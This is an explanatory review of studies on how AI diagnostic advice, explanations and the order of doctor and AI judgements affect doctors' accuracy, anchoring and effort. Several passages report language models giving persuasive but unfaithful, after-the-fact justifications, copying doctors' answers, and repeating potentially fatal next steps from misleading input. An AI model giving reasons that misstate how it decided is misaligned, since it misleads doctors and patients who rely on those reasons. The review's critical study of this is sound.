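An AI can give reasons along with its diagnosis. An image classifier might show a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced its answer, or similar past images. A language model can write out its reasoning. Developers hope these reasons will help doctors accept correct diagnoses and reject wrong ones.

An explanation can raise people's accuracy without helping them tell good advice from bad, because agreeing with the AI more often makes them more accurate if the AI is good enough. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found this pattern among 623 people without medical training who tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images with help from an AI classifier that was right about 10 of them. Some people saw only the classifier's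 prediction and confidence, while others also saw a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction alone | Prediction with written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| All images | +4.8 | +7.7 |

The written explanation made people follow the AI more, whether or not the AI was right. The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance, but the extra harm from wrong predictions was statistically significant (p = 0.035). If the effects in the first two rows stayed the same with a weaker classifier, the explanation would do more harm than good when the classifier was right less than about 58% of the time.

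To test whether explanations help doctors tell good advice from bad, an experiment has to include wrong advice and score doctors' performance on those cases separately. For example, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* could not answer this question because physicians in the study received only accurate advice.

### Persuasive and checkable explanations

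Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, distinguish three qualities of an explanation. It is correct if the medical facts in it are true, plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. An explanation can have any one of these qualities without the others.

A plausible explanation is persuasive, but it helps a doctor judge the advice only if it contains something the doctor can check, and the result of the check depends on whether the diagnosis is right. In one case that Xu and colleagues describe, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the prediction by pointing out that the mole was asymmetrical. Anyone can check for asymmetry, but irregular harmless moles are often asymmetrical too, so finding it hardly changes the odds of melanoma. A dermatologist would know this,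 but a layperson might see the asymmetry and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) discusses "placebic" explanations, which contain no useful information to check but can persuade people by looking informative.

### Written reasoning from GPT-4

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on doctors in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In late 2025, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases, typing in their answers. Each case had a description averaging about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI scans. A control group of 24 worked without AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

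| Format of the advice | Radiologists | Average length | Accuracy of GPT-4 alone | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the top one, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

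Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw one diagnosis (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list (p = 0.004). The reasoning helped radiologists, but there was no complementarity, because GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of them.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors. To test this, they measured how often the radiologists' answers matched GPT-4's, and separated the cases by whether its diagnosis and its explanation were right. When GPT-4 gave a list of diagnoses, they counted matches with the top one. The single-diagnosis format appears in every row because it sometimes included a brief rationale.

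| GPT-4's advice | One diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong answer about 30% of the time, compared with 63% to 80% for those who saw a list of possible diagnoses and 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis without reasoning. Showing the reasoning was therefore no better than showing a single diagnosis at keeping radiologists from repeating GPT-4's errors, but radiologists who saw it accepted more of the correct diagnoses.

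The second row also casts doubt on whether radiologists were checking the reasoning closely. They accepted correct diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was wrong as when it was right. They may have recognised these diagnoses from the scans, in which case the quality of the reasoning would not have mattered much.

The figures for wrong advice come from few cases. GPT-4 was wrong in four cases with step-by-step reasoning, in five with one diagnosis and in seven with the list, counting only the list's top item. Some of the list's wrong answers may simply have been more tempting than those in the other formats. A radiologist who gave the same wrong answer as the AI also didn't necessarily follow it, because doctors who can't see its advice often make the same mistake, as in the trial by Cusacovich and colleagues.

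Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named diseases looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. This would explain the high rates for the list, but the experiment did not test it.

### Was it the reasoning or the better advice?

Spitzer and colleagues used a different prompt to produce each format, and this sometimes led GPT-4 to give a different diagnosis. One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a mass in an eye that had been blind for years and more masses in her liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The step-by-step answer named melanoma of the eye that had spread. The list put metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma. A radiologist who saw the step-by-step answer therefore had better advice on this patient, whether or not the reasoning itself helped.

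The step-by-step version was correct in one more of the 20 cases than the single diagnosis was. That case could account for about 1 to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point advantage, depending on how many radiologists would have diagnosed it correctly despite wrong advice.

Reasoning kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnoses and explanations were correct. The odds of a right answer with reasoning were then about 1.7 times those with a single diagnosis and 2.8 times those with the list. The advantage disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and apparently 89.6% with a single diagnosis, though the paper prints two figures for the single-diagnosis group. The control group scored 77.6%.

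The percentages in this second check are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, and Spitzer and colleagues point out that the subset excludes cases where the AI's support made a larger difference. Radiologists with AI were also right so often that the subset can't have contained much wrong advice, so it can't show whether reasoning helps doctors spot errors.

Another analysis adjusted for the length of the advice, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time they spent. The advantage of reasoning over a single diagnosis then fell to about 2.5 points. This adjustment may overcorrect, because reasoning is necessarily longer than a plain answer and takes longer to read.

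The result could also reflect chance differences in skill between the groups, since the main comparison is between 23 radiologists and 24 others, and the researchers had no earlier test of their skill. Spitzer and colleagues recommend that future studies have the same doctors use several formats. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4's reasoned advice was better than no AI, but weak evidence that the reasoning itself was responsible. It provides no evidence that reasoning made radiologists better at rejecting wrong advice than a plain answer did.

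### Good arguments for wrong diagnoses

A study that included much more wrong advice found that well-argued explanations can do harm. Researchers at Seoul National University Hospital published it in *Radiology* in August 2026, and AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports the results. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays and other scans. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, they chose from a set of possible diagnoses, first without help and then with one of two language models.

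GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases. The older GPT-4o interpreted the images itself and was right in only 27%. The researchers also scored the quality of the models' rationales.

Better rationales made readers less likely to reject right suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). For example, if a reader would otherwise reject 30% of right suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones, better rationales would change those rates to 25% and 42%.

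AuntMinnie describes a patient for each effect. One had mucormycosis, a fungal infection, which three of five readers initially misdiagnosed. All five diagnosed it correctly after seeing the model's correct diagnosis and excellent rationale. The other had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lung. The model incorrectly suggested synovial sarcoma, a different tumour, with a rationale that scored four out of five, and four of five readers accepted that diagnosis.

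The researchers did not assign good and bad rationales at random, so the link may not be entirely causal. A good argument for a wrong diagnosis is easiest to write when the scan resembles that disease, so readers might make many of the same mistakes without reading a rationale. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the study had only ten readers.

Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). This fits the idea that a doctor needs enough knowledge to check an argument, though experts would probably also make fewer errors without any suggestions.

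The Korean study compared better and worse rationales, while the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues compared reasoning with other formats, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Both found signs that reasons help doctors accept correct advice. They differ on wrong advice, for which the Korean study has more cases but the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues has the randomised comparison.

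### Boxes, heat maps and text

Research on explanations for image classifiers had already found both effects. In 2024, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues tested 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, on eight chest X-rays each. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* summarises the experiment. A simulated AI either drew a box around the suspicious area or showed similar images from past patients.

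| Physicians' accuracy | Box on the image | Similar past images |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

On these figures, physicians would do better with the box than with similar images if the AI was right more than a quarter of the time. But the box did not help them recognise wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, they were right only about a quarter of the time with either explanation. A box shows a doctor where to look, which is useful if the disease is there, but it does not help distinguish pneumonia from something else in the same place. Because both groups saw an explanation, the comparison doesn't show whether either kind is better than none.

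Kayser and colleagues tested AI advice with and without explanations on 85 doctors and medical students who had training in chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's finding alone, or the finding with a heat map, a written explanation or both. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time. Three experienced radiologists scored how much correct information each explanation contained.

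Across all cases, the four displays made no significant difference to accuracy. When the AI was wrong, however, participants who saw only the written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Participants liked the written explanations best. They thought the AI with heat maps was less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier.

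The effect of an explanation depended on how well its quality matched the correctness of the diagnosis. When right diagnoses came with mostly correct explanations and wrong diagnoses with poor ones, combining a heat map with text raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested a partial collapse of the lung, and its poor explanations helped participants notice the error. When this pairing was reversed, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. For example, participants accepted a wrong diagnosis of bleeding in the lung more often when they saw its highly rated explanations.

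A hospital can't show only the explanations that match, because that would require knowing which diagnoses are right. So the lack of any overall difference is a better guide to what these explanations would achieve in practice. But Kayser and colleagues deliberately included explanations of widely varying quality, so a system with better explanations might do better.

Some experiments have found a clear benefit. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups detected about 90% of disease cases, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms, which occurred in about 23% of healthy patients with explanations and 32% without. Explanations could produce this result just by making radiologists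 agree with the AI more often, if the AI itself raised few false alarms.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who diagnosed a range of skin diseases. The share of cases in which their first answer was right rose by 25.8 percentage points with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the prediction plus a written explanation. This difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that explanations help.

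Wrong predictions hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues interpret this as resistance to bad advice. But the physicians were right in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. More promisingly, the correlation between the physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. If other studies find the same, explanations might help doctors to know when to ask for a second opinion, even if they don't improve the doctors' own diagnoses.

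Reviews can make the evidence look more favourable than it is. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes 34 studies that measured how explanations affected decision-making, and 23 reported a positive effect. Only six studies measured safety; two found a benefit and two found harm.

### Do the stated reasons reflect how the AI decided?

A doctor who reads an AI's reasoning may assume that it is faithful, meaning that it describes how the AI reached its diagnosis. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that explanations in medicine must be faithful, and warns that it is tempting to simply ask a language model to justify its answer.

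Much of the explanatory text in these experiments justified an answer that had already been chosen. In Kayser and colleagues' system, a classifier chose a finding and a text generator then wrote an explanation for it. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V to explain a separate program's prediction, so GPT-4V had no access to how that program had reached it. Even the step-by-step answer about the woman with the eye tumour gives the diagnosis first and the evidence afterwards. A language model generates each word from the ones before it, so reasons that come after a diagnosis can't have led to it.

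If a text generator's task is to support a given diagnosis, it will search for supporting evidence whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. A lack of good evidence might show in a poor explanation, but fluent writing can hide it. This may be why written explanations persuade people of wrong diagnoses as well as right ones.

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can use that reasoning to reach its answer, but the text may still leave out something that influenced the model. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that language models' explanations can be unfaithful, which makes the explanations of little use for checking how a model reasoned.

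Doctors can still use an unfaithful explanation to check a particular diagnosis. GPT-4's answer about the eye tumour included a point headed "Pathological Confirmation". The case description included the removal of the eye, partly to obtain tissue, but no laboratory result. A radiologist who compared the two texts could see that nothing had been confirmed, without knowing how GPT-4 had arrived at melanoma. The diagnosis was still correct, so a flaw in the explanation does not necessarily mean the answer is wrong.

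Faithfulness matters more when the AI relies on the wrong kind of evidence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. If an explanation leaves out what the AI relied on, a doctor can confirm every statement in it and still miss the fault. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* therefore recommends putting more effort into verifying an AI's answers than into explaining them.

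## Who should go first, the doctor or the AI?

A doctor can see an AI's diagnosis before forming an opinion, or only after recording one. Either order can lead to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to whichever answer came first. A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis first may miss its errors, while one who records their own first may ignore good advice.

Suppose a doctor and an AI would disagree about 40 patients, with the AI right about 24 and the doctor right about 16. If seeing the AI's advice first makes the doctor side with it three times out of four, the doctor gets 22 of the 40 right (18 + 4). If committing to a diagnosis first makes the doctor side with the AI only one time in four, the doctor gets 18 right (6 + 12). If the AI were right about only 16 of the 40, these results would be reversed.

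As with explanations, higher accuracy with the AI first may therefore reflect only greater deference to a better AI, not more appropriate reliance.

### Early experiments

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's predictions along with the image. The other eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis, which they could then revise.

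The radiologists who committed to an answer first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, which is about 5% of the number on which they had disagreed with it. These changes could have altered their accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Their reluctance was partly reasonable, because only 52% of the findings the AI flagged were present according to the reference standard.

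Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions before making their own judgement reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who committed to a judgement first. The table covers the findings experts were most likely to agree on, so its reference standard is the most reliable.

| Radiologists' accuracy | AI first | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
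| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Overall accuracy was 91% with the AI first and 90% with the radiologist first, while the AI alone reached 94%. The slightly higher accuracy with the AI first looks like the result of more deference to the AI rather than better judgement, though in such a small study the difference could be chance. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the order made little difference to how often radiologists reported what the AI had flagged.

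Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but radiologists who committed first rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, compared with 4.2 in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished case takes mental effort, like returning to a task after an interruption.

People other than vets also defer to advice they see first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement.

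In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues found a larger advantage for seeing the AI first. In one experiment, 12 radiologists read 240 knee scans, half in each order. In the other, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), and each person used only one order. The researchers simulated the AI in both experiments. Each table cell gives the accuracy of less experienced readers, then of more experienced ones.

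| Task | No AI | Doctor first | AI first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, diagnosis only | 77%, 81% | 84%, 85% | 81%, 85% | 80% |
| Knee scans, diagnosis and heat map | 77%, 81% | 73%, 80% | 83%, 86% | 80% |
| ECGs, diagnosis only | 45%, 66% | 63%, 68% | 83%, 82% | 70% |

For the knee scans, radiologists did significantly better on average when they saw the AI's prediction first (p = 0.033), but the advantage came from the cases with a heat map. When the AI gave only a diagnosis, radiologists who made their own diagnosis first did at least as well.

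The ECG result is much more striking, because readers who saw the AI first beat both the AI and unaided readers by at least 12 points. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that readers who had already committed to a diagnosis clung to it when the AI contradicted them. But order alone can't easily explain such a large advantage. Even if the readers who saw the AI first accepted all its correct diagnoses, they must also have corrected at least 40% of its errors. Less experienced readers got only 45% of all cases right without AI, so they would have needed to judge almost perfectly when to follow the AI and when to overrule it. Only the readers who committed first gave unaided answers, so the experiment can't show whether the two groups were equally skilled at the start.

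Yin, Ngiam and Tan found the opposite in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*. Physicians thought aloud while diagnosing cases. Some received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis, some received it alongside the clinical information, and some received none. Those who received it after an initial diagnosis had the best accuracy and calibration, and those who received none had the worst.

In the recordings of their reasoning, physicians who diagnosed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons, which may explain the benefit. They were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, so the benefit did not come only from deferring more or less often. Thinking aloud may have contributed, since a physician who has to explain each step might find it harder to dismiss the AI's reasons without considering them.

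### *From Tool to Teammate*

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with a language model as the AI. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians each worked through up to six written cases in an hour.

The researchers used detailed instructions, rather than retraining, to have GPT-4 diagnose the case independently and then combine its diagnoses with the physician's in a single table. For each diagnosis, the table showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed it, and summarised the evidence for and against. The physician could then discuss the case with the AI.

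In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference works. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, saw its analysis and the combined table, and kept or revised what they had written. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering, and the combined table was optional.

Physicians scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from. The scale covered the plausibility of the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

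| | Average score | Gain over conventional resources, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | – |
| AI second | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15.0) |

Both orders produced augmentation. Neither produced complementarity, because the AI alone averaged 87%.

The 3.0-point difference between the two orders was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so it doesn't show that the orders are equally good. The data are consistent with a seven-point advantage for AI first or a small advantage for AI second.

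The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most directly affect a patient's care. This is suggestive, but it was one of several secondary results. The test also appears to have treated cases as independent, although each physician contributed about four. If so, the result looks more certain than it is.

Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians often revised their answers. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 AI-second cases and fell in 12. The combined table may have made disagreements harder to ignore. However, GPT-4 left it out in 10% of AI-second cases, which may have put that group at a disadvantage.

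### Serial and concurrent work on rare diseases

In a March 2026 study, physicians who made a diagnosis before reviewing the AI's suggestions (serial work) ended up agreeing with the AI more than those who had the suggestions along with the case (concurrent work). The study, *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), tested PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature, on 82 difficult hormone-related cases, most of them rare diseases.

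| Physicians | Way of working | First-choice diagnosis correct | Correlation with PULSE's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 junior specialists | Serial | 48% to 56% | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| 3 other junior specialists | Concurrent | 45% to 60% | 0.29 to 0.60 |
| 3 residents | Concurrent | 49% to 62% | 0.39 to 0.75 |

PULSE alone was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for unaided junior specialists and 23% for unaided residents. All 11 assisted physicians did better than the unaided average for their level.

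Anchoring on the AI would have produced the opposite correlations. Huang, Ling and colleagues suggest that concurrent physicians used PULSE as another source of information while keeping their independent judgement. That independence helped in the 4% to 17% of cases where concurrent physicians were right and PULSE was wrong, but hurt in the 7% to 24% where PULSE was right and they were wrong.

The study had too few physicians to show which way of working is better. Each arrangement used different physicians, so a few independent-minded ones could account for the low correlations. The best concurrent resident beat PULSE by only four cases out of 82. Serial physicians also had a second chance at each case with PULSE's answer in front of them, which might explain why so many moved towards it.

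The serial specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors after seeing the AI's advice. The physicians in the RareLens study, who also committed to a diagnosis first, corrected about half of theirs at the first visit. Committing to a diagnosis evidently doesn't stop doctors from changing it when the AI is much more accurate than they are and the disease is unfamiliar.

### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

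Language models can also anchor on a physician's answers. In the AI-second group of the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 received these answers along with the case and was instructed to ignore them until it had completed its own analysis, but it often failed to do so. In a sample of 29 such cases, the list it was meant to produce independently included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When GPT-4 had not seen a physician's answers, its lists included all three diagnoses from a comparable physician only 3% of the time.

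Doctors' input can improve the AI's answer. Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, tested five language models on 35 complex cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. When the models received pooled lists of diagnoses from several resident physicians, they were more likely to include the correct diagnosis and to rank it first. A single physician's list sometimes improved the models' answers and sometimes made them worse. Pooling probably works better because physicians who make different mistakes are still likely to share some correct ideas.

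Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how correct and misleading lists of possible diagnoses affected AI models' answers on 61 published cases. They tested eight models, varying how much reasoning the models did before answering, for 21 versions in all. Each version diagnosed each case first without a list, then with an expert's list that included the correct diagnosis, and then with a misleading list that omitted it.

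The expert's list raised every version's chance of including the correct diagnosis, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The misleading list lowered that chance by an average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o's chance fell by 29.8 points, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro showed no drop. GPT-5's fell by 10.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings.

The larger gain does not mean that the doctor should show the AI their list first. Some of the gain is copying, as Lopez and colleagues acknowledge, and a doctor who has already thought of the correct diagnosis learns little when the AI repeats it. The AI could still help by moving that diagnosis to the top, and all 21 versions ranked the correct diagnosis first more often when given the expert's list. But an independent opinion is most useful when the doctor has missed the diagnosis, and in those cases the doctor's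 list makes the AI worse.

Copying also invites signal dependence neglect, because a doctor may take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it partly repeats the doctor's own view.

The misleading input also included next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest. Clinicians had rated some of these steps as potentially fatal, and the models repeated 32% of those on average. The figure fell to 5% when Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times and counted only the steps it repeated in more than half of the runs. Telling the AI that the clinician was unsure also restored accuracy lost to misleading input in the three models they tested, and it preserved the benefit of expert input.

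A simpler precaution is to give the AI only the facts of the case and save its answer before it sees the doctor's. The doctor can still commit to a diagnosis before reading the AI's answer. Both opinions are then independent at the start, which a rule for combining separate diagnoses also requires.

### Order or a second look?

When a doctor answers, sees the AI's advice and answers again, some of the improvement may come from considering the case twice, because people can notice their own mistakes without advice. *From Tool to Teammate* took its score for conventional resources from the AI-second group's first answers, so the 6.8-point gain includes any benefit of reconsidering.

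If reconsidering without AI would have added three points, the advice itself added only 3.8. The AI-first group did not have to take a second look, and requiring one might have widened its 3.0-point lead. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, an extra look would instead favour the physicians who received advice after an initial diagnosis.

How much a second look helps probably depends on the task. In the skin lesion experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, a second look with unhelpful support did not raise accuracy, but people diagnosed those images in about six seconds. A doctor can overlook more on a first reading of a long written case.

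Separating the two effects would take at least three randomly assigned groups, all of which answer each case twice.

| Group | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Without AI | Without AI |
| AI second | Without AI | With AI |
| AI first | With AI | With AI |

In the group without AI, the improvement from the first answer to the second would measure the benefit of a second look. The difference between that group's final answers and those of the AI-second group would measure what the advice adds after doctors have committed to an answer. Comparing the final answers of the two groups with AI would show the effect of order, provided that both saw the same advice in the same format. Researchers would also need to record the time spent on each answer, in case one order made doctors work longer.

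Trials of who should go first would have to score cases with right and wrong advice separately, as tests of explanations must. This is harder when the AI goes first, because nobody knows what the doctor would have said alone. The unaided first answers of the other two groups would give an estimate of how often doctors make the AI's mistakes without seeing its advice.

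## Does AI advice change how hard doctors look and think?

AI advice could make doctors work less, because part of the job seems done, or more, because they have another opinion to consider. Effort means the time, visual attention and reasoning a doctor spends on a case, and these can change separately. For example, a radiologist may spend the same 30 seconds on a mammogram but look at different parts of it, or look at all of it but think less about what it shows.

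Effort can make a diagnosis more accurate, but a doctor who spends longer on one patient has less time for others.

### Reading time

In the experiment with 227 radiologists, the AI's predictions made reading about 4% slower. The radiologists took 154 seconds per patient with the X-ray alone. The table shows Agarwal and colleagues' estimates of how much time each kind of extra information added and how it affected error, with standard errors in brackets.

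| Added to the X-ray | Extra time per patient | Change in average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI predictions | 5.9 seconds (2.3) | +0.3 (0.4) |
| Clinical history | 8.1 seconds (2.5) | −0.9 (0.4) |
| Both | 12.8 seconds | −0.5 |

Radiologists spent slightly longer on cases when they had the patient's history, and they became more accurate. They also spent longer when they had the AI's predictions, but their accuracy did not improve on average.

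Time is a crude measure of effort, though. The 33 radiologists who read the same patients in four sessions took about 206 seconds per patient in the first session and 126 in the last. Their average error did not rise, and may have fallen by about two points. By the last session they knew the software and had already seen every X-ray three times, so they could work faster without being less careful. The AI still added about four seconds per patient in that session, but this estimate is too uncertain to show whether practice removes the delay.

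Agarwal and colleagues also offered some radiologists a bonus: a chance to win $120 that rose with the accuracy of their probabilities. The bonus did not significantly change their accuracy or reading time. When radiologists could see the AI's predictions, they moved 3.3 points closer to them without the bonus and 5.4 points closer with it. That difference alone is larger than random variation would usually produce, but a joint test of all the bonus's effects on this measure was not significant (p = 0.17).

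The bonus was probably too small to show whether money matters. Agarwal and colleagues set it so that 30% of pilot participants would win. If the lottery used a uniform random draw, a typical radiologist who cut their squared error by a tenth would have raised their chance of winning from 30% to 37%. That increase would have been worth about $8 for reading 60 patients' X-rays, which took nearly three hours. Agarwal and colleagues put a radiologist's wage at $3.60 a minute, so $8 pays for just over two minutes of work.

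### Where mammogram readers look

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used eye-tracking to study how an AI's mistakes affect breast cancer screening. Ten readers from the UK's national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial program that scored suspicious areas out of 100 and marked those scoring 10 or more. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the program got wrong.

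| Cases the AI got wrong | Median reader without AI | Median reader with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers it left unmarked | Found 71% | Found 39% |
| 14 cancer-free cases it marked | Cleared 21% | Cleared 39% |

A typical reader found ten of the unmarked cancers without the AI, but only five or six with it. This looks like automation bias, with readers treating the absence of a mark as evidence of no cancer.

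The second row is more surprising, because readers cleared more healthy women even though the AI had wrongly marked something in each case. This may be because a low score on a mark reassures readers more than the mark itself alarms them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI showed three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall when working alone, but only two did with the AI.

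In both rows, readers recalled fewer women in the second round. The round without AI always came first, so readers may have become less willing to recall anyone, whatever the AI showed. This could explain part of both results, and a study that varied the order of the rounds could measure how much.

The eye-tracking changes were smaller than the change in sensitivity. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. When the AI had marked a healthy woman's mammogram, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that correct marks did not change how readers looked at the mammograms, and quotes Taib and colleagues as attributing the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses".

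But a 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain why readers found only about half as many of these cancers. The rate covers the whole case, so readers may have looked much less at the cancer itself and almost as much at everything else. Or they may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. In that case, the AI changed their judgement more than their search, and telling them to look for longer would not help much. Counting fixations on the cancer itself would help show which happened.

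In an earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. They also spent more of their fixation time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. They took 30.8 seconds per case with AI and 29.4 without, a difference that *Sharper Screening* reports as not significant.

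Both studies' results make sense if readers' attention follows the AI's marks. This helps when the cancer is in a marked area and does harm when it is somewhere else, so the overall effect depends on how often the AI misses cancers. If readers lose 32 points of sensitivity on the cancers the AI misses, as in the study by Taib and colleagues, and it misses one in ten, they need to gain 3.6 points on the other nine to offset this loss. If it misses three in ten, they need to gain nearly 14 points on the other seven.

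The 32-point loss may not apply to routine screening, because the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 test cases and the readers had little experience of using AI. Readers who have worked for years with a reliable program might trust it even more when it flags nothing. Paola Clauser, a radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced radiologists might overlook a change in the AI's performance after a software update, and recommends that each hospital test its AI regularly.

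Readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no AI marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more, so Taib and colleagues advise developers to make the AI miss fewer cancers without adding marks. These aims conflict within any given program, because lowering its threshold to catch more cancers also adds marks. Some of the extra time may also be due to the cases themselves, since mammograms with many marks may be harder to read anyway.

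### Does AI draw attention away from the patient's history?

Doctors do not always use the patient history they have, even without AI advice. In *CheXthought*, radiologists who had some clinical context referred to it in 54.9% of their written explanations, and the rate was similar at every level of training.

*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, presents evidence that AI predictions make radiologists worse at using clinical history. Radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and clinical history. Without the AI, history brought their assessments closer to a fully informed benchmark, most of all in the cases where it was most valuable. With the AI, history moved their assessments further from the benchmark in those same cases.

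A doctor who reasons correctly should give the patient's history less weight when an AI is available, because the AI makes the evidence from the image more precise. Suppose the image has a precision of 3 and the history a precision of 1, so the history should get 25% of the weight. If the AI raises the precision of the image evidence to 4, the history's share should fall to 20%. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* found that the value of history fell about 2.6 times as much as this kind of calculation predicts. In the example, the history's share would fall by 13 percentage points instead of 5, to 12%.

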